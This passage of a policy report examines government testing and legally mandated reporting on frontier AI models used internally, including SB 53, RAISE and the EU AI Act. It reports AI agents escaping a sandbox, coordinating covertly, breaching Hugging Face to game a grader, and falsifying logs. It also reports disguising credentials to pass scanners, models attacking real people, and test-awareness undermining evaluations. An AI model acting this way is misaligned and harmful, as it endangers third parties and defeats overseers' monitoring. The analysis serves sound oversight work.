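The researchers also checked whether the models could tell that the workplace was fake. They took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, recreated the tasks in the simulator, and asked models to pick out the test. Guessing would be right half the time. The most accurate model, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time, and most others did worse than chance. But the models could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests when asked to compare them with real work, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive.

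In 12.7% of cases, the Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test. The rate was 17.1% when it reasoned before answering. The corresponding rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but that is weak evidence because AISI could not see GPT-5's reasoning.

### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a model is capable of behaving badly, and testers can change one detail at a time to find out why. Simulations are much less useful for showing that a model is safe. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of not being caught. They also tested only for sabotage of safety research, leaving out dangers such as poisoned training data.

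A model can pass a test for sabotage and still sabotage many tasks at work. Suppose testers ran 300 independent simulations and found no sabotage. A model that sabotages 1% of its tasks would have about a 5% chance of sabotaging none of the 300, so the testers could not confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. If staff then gave the model 10,000 similar tasks, it could sabotage almost 100 of them. Even this estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way at work as it does in the simulation.

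Developers can make more representative simulations because they have records of real internal work. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool, to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models. These results can both be right, since ordinary coding and difficult hacking exercises put a model under different pressures, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of how Astra behaves in general.

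AISI has seen a model confuse a simulation with reality. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model had described these people as simulated. It submitted a malicious code change and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without access to the real internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run they observed. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When they also added a section telling it not to attack,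 it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

A model's answers to questions about its behaviour can be a poor guide to what it does during a long task. A government could ask a release candidate about company rules, get sensible answers, and still learn little about how the model would behave in internal use when a rule got in the way of its task.

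Clean results may also become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it was more aware that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the investigation because it was so aware of being in a simulation that they could not trust the results.

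Dismissing bad results for the same reason would be a mistake. A developer might argue that a model misbehaved only because it knew nothing was real, but Mythos 5 believed something similar about real people and was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They also warn that this kind of faulty reasoning can mislead monitors. In a separate incident, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A company could keep a promise to monitor all internal use and still miss behaviour like this.

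AISI published an update on its sabotage tests in April 2026, covering more recent models. Its access has improved in one respect. The Mythos 5 investigators could read the full reasoning of every model they analysed, including OpenAI's. But testers still can't tell from a model's reasoning which permissions it has when its developer uses it internally.

### Mistakes to avoid when reading about government tests

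Most mistakes come from treating a true statement about a test as evidence for something the testers did not examine.

- **Taking "tested by CAISI" in a system card as evidence about internal safeguards.** CAISI often tests models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Its results may not describe the safeguards on the public product, let alone those inside the company.
- **Treating a test before release as a test before use.** AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the public got it. To conclude that AISI tested it before OpenAI's staff used it, a reader would need the dates of both the test and the first internal use.
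- **Assuming that a tester who had the last model also had this one.** Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model whose pre-release evaluations left out AISI, according to ITPro. AISI's work on earlier Anthropic models says nothing about whether it had early access to a particular later one.
- **Confusing a company's monitoring with outside testing.** Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model). Soon afterwards, it describes an outside partner's discovery that the model had exploited a flaw in its sandbox. The percentage is Anthropic's own figure and covers only what Anthropic monitored. It would also allow for almost 100 such cases in every million completions.
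- **Taking silence as proof that no test took place.** Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written question about whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested. AISI may have tested a model without anyone announcing it.
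- **Taking silence as approval.** Government testers may have found a problem and told only the developer. Unless they publish a result, the lack of a public objection does not show that they were satisfied with the model, or that they looked at the promise in question.

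## A worked case: the internal OpenAI model behind the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI and outside researchers later published dated accounts, so readers can compare events inside the company with what government testers could have received and what OpenAI had promised.

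### The sequence of events

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. It ran many copies of each model as agents, which work through long tasks on their own. For these tests, it turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, so that the safeguards would not hide what the models could do. The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report with those of the public statements.

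| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. Agents reached the internet and began working together without permission. | OpenAI had not noticed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. | Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but did not know whose model was behind it. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach. | The public and law enforcement knew that AI agents had attacked, but not which model they ran on. |
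| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. | OpenAI had not yet found evidence that its own models were responsible. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the connection. | OpenAI and Hugging Face knew. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. | The public knew. |
| 23 July | Reuters reported that a White House adviser had received a briefing. | At least one senior US official knew. |
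| 28 July | OpenAI clarified that the main model was an internal-only prototype. | The public learned the model's status. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. | The public learned the scale of the attack and of the earlier warnings. |

OpenAI had several of those warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They repaired it, and the hacking evaluations resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message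 board or understand its significance.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That description is generous, because the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists the week's delay among the main findings of the company's report.

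Some law enforcement agencies knew of the attack before OpenAI did, because Hugging Face had reported it to them. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had also notified federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not answered similar questions by publication. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) does not establish who briefed the adviser, Michael Kratsios, or whether the briefing came before the public announcement. It is also unclear when CAISI or UK AISI found out. According to Arnold and Llerena, state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

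In the last week of August, about six weeks after the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents, and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its records, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### The status of the main model

OpenAI's first statement described the main model as "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers could reasonably have assumed it was a release candidate that government testers already had or would soon receive. A week later, OpenAI wrote that the model was "an internal-only research prototype and was never intended for public release". There was therefore no planned release that could have led to a government test.

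According to the technical report, OpenAI trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and a small number of staff used it for internal research. So OpenAI was both testing the unreleased model and using it. The model probably counts as internally deployed under Charnock and colleagues' definition, since AI research is one of their privileged tasks. But the public has little more than OpenAI's one-sentence description of that use. The outside investigators set out to establish whether the models were internally deployed or only being tested, and OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about how it had trained and used the prototype.

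A model that is never released can still influence models that are, for example by generating their training data. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype and other models derived from it. The investigators' remit did not cover whether the prototype would eventually have contributed to a product.

The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an ordinary release on 9 July, after the evaluations had restarted and two days before the break-in. The copies being tested had fewer safeguards than the ones customers received.

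OpenAI's clarification also stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement did not cover a separate incident on 19 July, when a second internal-only model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model, but its later training was different. At least two models that OpenAI did not intend to release therefore broke through its controls in July.

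By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work involving the prototype's family of models, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Even the company's list of its internal models may therefore have been incomplete.

### Whether any government test would have reached it

None of the published testing arrangements had a trigger that applied to the prototype. They all centre on an upcoming release, either to the public or to trusted partners, and neither was planned for the prototype. The framework for carrying out Executive Order 14409 was also still incomplete in July.

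OpenAI could still have volunteered the model for testing under the order or its agreement with CAISI, but no public account of the incident mentions that it did. The company's safety framework also left outside testing to its discretion. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

All three arrangements cover hacking, so the range of risks was not the obstacle. But much of their detail is secret, and Gizmodo reported that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reviews. A government could therefore have tested the prototype without the public finding out. The evidence supports the claim that no published release trigger applied, but it doesn't rule out that a government saw the model.

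In its July statement, OpenAI cited a UK AISI evaluation showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, complex hacking operations. The outside investigators estimated that Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack and the prototype for about 95%. So a government had tested Sol, but no known government test covered the prototype.

### Which of OpenAI's promises were engaged

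The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was in force at the time, had already warned that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. At least four of the framework's commitments were relevant, but the public record does not clearly show that OpenAI broke any of them.

OpenAI promises to test a significant internal agent before deployment if it substantially advances what the most capable systems can do. The prototype may have met this condition, since OpenAI described it as more capable than Sol. But the breach happened during a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI may have been doing the testing it promised. To check whether OpenAI kept the promise, an outsider would need to know when staff first used the prototype for research and which tests OpenAI had completed by then.

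OpenAI also promises safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High hacking ability. The prototype's deployment could count as small because only a few employees used it, or as large because OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents across several models in the July evaluations. The company could also argue that an evaluation is not a deployment at all. The promise would then cover a misaligned model when it helps engineers with their work, but not during evaluations like the one in which it attacked another company.

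The same High rating triggers security controls during development. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. That access is a good reason to ask whether the controls met OpenAI's High standard, though it is not evidence that anyone stole the prototype's weights.

It is harder to judge whether the prototype reached the Critical threshold for hacking, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development. A model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which sounds close to this definition. But the attack took hundreds of agents, and the threshold may describe what one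 agent can do.

On 28 July, OpenAI promised to review the incident under the framework with its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. The review's dated conclusions would show how the company rated the prototype and why. OpenAI had stopped training the model on 25 July, so it may have done what the Critical rule would have required without deciding that the rule applied.

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. It had made no clear promise to monitor those evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but probably flattering, because the company improved its monitors after studying this attack.

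OpenAI has since adopted a monitoring rule based on a model's capability. The rule requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. In August, OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. The rule would have covered the prototype. An outsider could check compliance by comparing a list of evaluations with the monitoring logs.

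### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour. They spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

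OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read came from the last week. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, about which models were involved and how the agents behaved. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore could not determine, for most of the promises discussed above, whether OpenAI had kept them.

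Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning. On the first two visits they had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The later, broader set covered the great majority of agents that used the main message board, and it led the investigators to revise their report substantially. An outside assessment can therefore depend heavily on which records the developer chooses to provide.

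They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up work, followed one another's instructions and did things they could not have done alone.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers, but they wrongly believed the program would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. This finding corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models were after the solutions to the test.

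Some of the agents' attempts to hide their cheating affected the evidence. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the records, and all of these appeared to be small experiments. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors and graders ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not settle this. Anyone using logs to verify a promise would need to know which ones the models could alter.

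OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR reports that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but METR stands by its conclusions.

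The investigators could not question the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught Sol making mistakes and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The broad findings on scale rest on large datasets and are fairly secure, but accounts of what individual agents did and why deserve more caution.

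### Evaluation and everyday use

The breach is weaker evidence about everyday internal use than about testing. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and set tasks that were sometimes impossible. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These were OpenAI's own tests, but they suggest that an engineer using the same model with good safeguards would face a much lower risk. Even a low rate could matter when thousands of agents can communicate, because one that succeeds can show the others what to do.

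The episode that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the breach, gives better evidence about ordinary work. The model trained for long tasks had posted results publicly against instructions and disguised a credential to get past a scanner. Staff had limited access to this model, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI noticed the behavior while monitoring the model's use and paused access. By the time of the disclosure, it had restored limited access with new safeguards and reported no serious attempts to get around them in the several weeks since.

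The consequences were much milder than at Hugging Face. The model's public post contained a useful research idea, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition credited it. That post came from an internal evaluation, but the wider episode shows that models can also get around controls during monitored internal use. It also supports OpenAI's view that limited access and close monitoring can catch problems that tests miss. In the Hugging Face case, the monitoring that might have caught the problem was not running on the evaluations.

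### Whether a government test would have predicted the attack

A government tester with a copy of the prototype would probably have found that it was very good at hacking, but would have found it much harder to predict that it would attack an uninvolved company. That behaviour depended on many agents sharing internal services, long working times and tasks without a known solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A tester who ran separate copies on a secure government system might never have seen agents work together in this way. The prototype had also learned some of its habits during training at OpenAI, where agents had already been misusing shared services.

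Government tests can bring out similar behaviour. In the same month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK AISI evaluation. A high hacking score from an outside tester might also have persuaded OpenAI to strengthen its test environment before restarting evaluations on 7 July, even if the tester had not foreseen the attack. But OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it still restarted the evaluations after repairs it considered sufficient.

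The most specific warnings were the staff observations in late May, the alert on 27 June and the findings on 5 July. All were in OpenAI's records or known to its employees, so a government that had received only the model would have had none of them.

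## Using legally required reports where testing does not reach

Some laws now require developers to give governments some of the information in their internal records, such as risk assessment results and details of serious incidents. California and New York have rules specifically about internal use. The European Union's AI Act may cover internal use too.

Unlike the testing arrangements, a duty to report can apply to a model that the developer never plans to release. A report can also describe the company's conduct, such as who reviewed a model before staff used it.

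But a report is the developer's own account. The result of a UK AISI test of how well a model hacks does not depend on the developer's opinion of the model. An official who reads that a company monitors all its internal models would need the monitoring logs to find out whether the claim is true. The claim still has some value, because later evidence can contradict it and the company may face a penalty if it is false.

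### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Under the law, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model outside the company. Kwon and Casper identify several other duties that cover internal use. Most apply only to the largest companies, which the law calls "large frontier developers".

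Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

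ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law also holds developers to the commitments they publish. Some voluntary promises about internal use have therefore become enforceable. However, a promise that appears in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but not in its Frontier Governance Framework may not be binding under SB 53, so it is worth checking which document contains a promise before relying on it.

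The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". This is the closest the law comes to a trigger based on internal deployment. But the law does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. OpenAI's promise about "large-scale" internal deployment has the same weakness.

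Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates in writing, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). A developer could therefore report less often than quarterly.

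The public cannot read these summaries because *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. The state receives only a summary, without the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper note that the office or the state's attorney general may pass reports to the federal government. California could in principle alert CAISI to an internal model worth testing, but the law doesn't require it to.

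Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must note whether the incident involved internal use. Before passing the bill, lawmakers changed it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Among other changes, they made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

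SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on any investigation. The protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice that a monitor is switched off may not qualify. Late amendments also removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these changes for narrowing who is eligible. This matters for internal use because employees are often the only people who could notice when a company breaks its commitments.

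### California's first year

The Hugging Face breach was the first prominent test of SB 53's incident rules. California said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

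California has since used stronger tools. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026)). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). With a subpoena, the state can demand original records, such as access lists and dated approvals, which a quarterly summary need not include. But Bonta acted after the breach had become public, and a broken promise that caused no visible harm would probably not have led to a subpoena.

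The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI released its Astra models in September without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the allegation as a possible breach of SB 53. Outsiders could notice that these assessments were missing because they were supposed to be public, but could not have noticed a missing summary of internal risks, which only the state receives.

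The same confidentiality makes it hard to judge how well the law has worked. The public cannot tell how many summaries companies filed in the first year, which models they covered, or whether officials questioned any of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats several basic matters as choices California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

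Researchers also disagree about how much the state can verify. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that relies on companies to design their own risk management and "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". ARI argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify those claims, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper also find no independent verification mechanism.

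These views are compatible if the first describes what the law is meant to achieve and the others describe how it works now. California can investigate when it suspects a violation, as it did with OpenAI, but it has no routine inspections that would give it grounds for suspicion.

Newer state laws do not yet fill this gap. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and that AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

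Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Eight days later, the state published recommendations that go further, including broader incident reporting and mandatory independent checks during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These are proposals, so a checker should not treat them as companies' existing duties.

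There is still a good case for reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* cites the regular updates as a benefit, which give the state repeated chances to learn about a company's risks. A series of summaries could also reveal contradictions that a single one would not, if officials have the time and expertise to compare them.

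### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, copies most of California's approach to internal use. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they assess risks from internal use, review those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and send confidential quarterly summaries. The law also does not define "extensively."

Kwon and Casper identify four main differences:

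- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is the same.
- Large developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew the registration every two years.
- The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A model that staff use only in California might fall outside it.
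- It has no whistleblower protections like California's.

Registration gives New York a list of companies to question, and California has no such list. New York can't learn from registration which internal models those companies run or how capable the models are.

The shorter deadline could help when a company keeps an incident quiet. Suppose the Hugging Face breach had qualified under both laws, and both deadlines had run from 20 July 2026, when OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI would have had until 23 July to tell New York and until 4 August to tell California. It announced its role publicly on 21 July, so neither deadline would have made it disclose sooner. Neither would have helped during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

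Kwon and Casper describe the New York law as it stood in January 2026, so anyone relying on a particular section should check the current amended text. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. On that timetable, developers have not yet had to file anything under it, so a missing New York report from 2026 is not evidence of a violation.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. AEI groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That description is too general to show that Illinois requires reports on internal use. Confirming this would require finding a specific duty in the law's text and checking what triggers it, who receives the report and when the duty starts.

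### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU argument depends on the distinction between a general-purpose model and an AI system built around one. The Act applies to a system when its provider places it on the market or "puts it into service", but to a general-purpose model only when the provider places it on the market.

Under Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that this can cover a company that gives an internal system to its own staff in Europe. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external users, and Article 2 does not expressly exclude internal use.

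Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends the argument from systems to models. It states that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model usually needs tools and permissions to be useful inside a company, so most internally deployed models would be part of such a system. If this reading is correct, the duties for general-purpose models could start with internal use.

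The most serious obstacle to this reading is that, under the same recital, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* mentions this exception only in a footnote, but the exception could decide many cases. A developer could argue that an agent helping its researchers is purely internal, and a regulator could reply that the agent's work is essential to the company's next product. The regulator's reply seems stronger for a model that writes training code than for one that summarises meetings.

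Article 2(6) is one of two other, narrower exceptions. It exempts models and systems that a provider specifically develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption may not cover AI research at a frontier developer, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

The Act does not explain the difference, so *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* borrows from EU chemicals law, which looks at the scale and purpose of research. By those criteria, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would probably be exempt, but a system that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not. Scale is an imperfect guide, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Purpose can also be unclear when a scientific discovery later improves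 a product.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a system into service or places it on the market. The exemption ends once staff start using the system, so a company could avoid duties for longer by describing early internal use as testing. The OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face breach would have been hard to classify because OpenAI was both testing it and using it.

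Whether the Act applies also depends on where people use the system and its output. If a US developer gives an internal coding agent to engineers in Dublin, they would be using the system in the Union, which fits Article 3(11). If only engineers in San Francisco use the agent but send its research results to Dublin, Article 2(1)(c) might still apply, because it covers systems whose output is used in the Union. If neither the agent nor its output reaches Europe, the case for applying the Act is much weaker.

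The argument that the Act covers internal systems in European offices is fairly strong, but Recital 97's exception makes it less certain that the Act covers the models inside them. Kwon and Casper also think that most internally deployed models would be covered, but this isn't independent support because they rely on an earlier version of the same legal analysis. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a checker should not treat the Act as clearly requiring reports on internal-only models.

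### What the EU receives, and what it can demand

The Code of Practice sets out how developers that sign it can meet the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Under Measure 4.2, they may continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of severe risk.

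The detailed evidence goes into a Model Report, which must cover the model's past uses and outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI systems. These details would be very useful for checking a promise about internal use.

A developer must send the AI Office a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the Office mainly receives the developer's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its procedures. It should also hear about serious incidents, which signatories must report at any stage of a model's life. Kwon and Casper conclude that European regulators may learn about a company's policies and accidents, but little about what its internal models can do.

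The reports are tied to the market because the Act grew out of product safety law. A manufacturer usually develops a product, checks it and then sells it, so the sale is a sensible time to require the paperwork. But AI developers can get great value from a model before they sell it, or even if they never sell it. If the broader reading of Recital 97 is right, putting an internal system into service could count as market placement, and the detailed report would be due much earlier.

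The AI Office has stronger legal powers than the US and UK testing bodies. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow the Commission, acting through the Office, to request documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and require the provider to reduce the model's risks. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

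The Office could use these powers to start checking the claims in a Model Report. For example, if a company claimed in its report that it had tested a model before using it internally, the Office could ask for the dated results. But the Office can only use these powers on models that the Act covers and that the Office knows about.

### A model that changes between reports

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that recur across these laws: unclear scope, fixed checkpoints for systems that keep changing, and regulators who know much less than the companies they oversee. The scope is unclear because terms such as "extensively" are undefined and the reach of Recital 97 is disputed.

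A company might assess an internal model in January, then spend February training it further every day, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March the model could be much more capable than the one the company assessed. SB 53 and RAISE let the company set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, so it could decide each day that the latest change was too small to require them.

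Small changes can add up quickly. Suppose the company assesses the model on 31 January and then makes one change a day, each raising the model's score on some dangerous ability by 1%. Suppose also that the company considers a 5% increase substantial.

| Date | Increase since the previous day | Increase since the January assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 1% | 1% |
| 5 February | 1% | 5.1% |
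| 28 February | 1% | 32% |
| 31 March | 1% | 80% |

The model crosses the threshold on 5 February if the company compares each version with the one it assessed, but no change reaches the threshold if it compares each version only with the previous day's. The company could therefore avoid a new disclosure for two months by choosing the daily comparison, without hiding any change. A checker should look in the framework for the version the company uses as its baseline.

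A quarterly summary at the end of March might not bring the state's information up to date. SB 53 requires a summary of any assessment the developer has made, so if the company has not repeated its January assessment, the summary could arguably describe the January version of the model. The state would then receive an accurate summary about a model that staff no longer use.

Even if a model doesn't change, the first quarterly summary to cover its internal use may arrive after outsiders already have the model. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely for 42 days before partners got it. If a 42-day period begins on a random date, the chance that a quarterly deadline falls within it is about 46% (42 days out of 91). For a 64-day period, the chance is 70%.

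The EU Code deals with change more directly. Signatories must reassess risks after certain changes, such as more computing power or access to new tools, and update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially. But the company still decides whether its earlier safety case holds, so it could dismiss each small change as the company in the example does.

Kwon and Casper suggest requiring new assessments after specific events, such as a model gaining a dangerous ability or access to an important system. They also suggest that companies keep records of each modification for regulators to inspect. Event-based assessments would produce more timely reports, but there could be disputes about whether an event had occurred. Records would be more useful for checking afterwards whether a promise was kept, though regulators would need staff who could interpret them.

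More specific questions would also help. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal deployments companies should disclose. They propose asking how long models work without human direction, roughly how many employees have access, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A regulator could compare such answers each quarter and check them against company records, which would be much harder to do with a statement that the company has "appropriate oversight".

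### Working out what a report can establish

Someone who wants to know whether a legally required report supports a promise about internal use can work through these steps:

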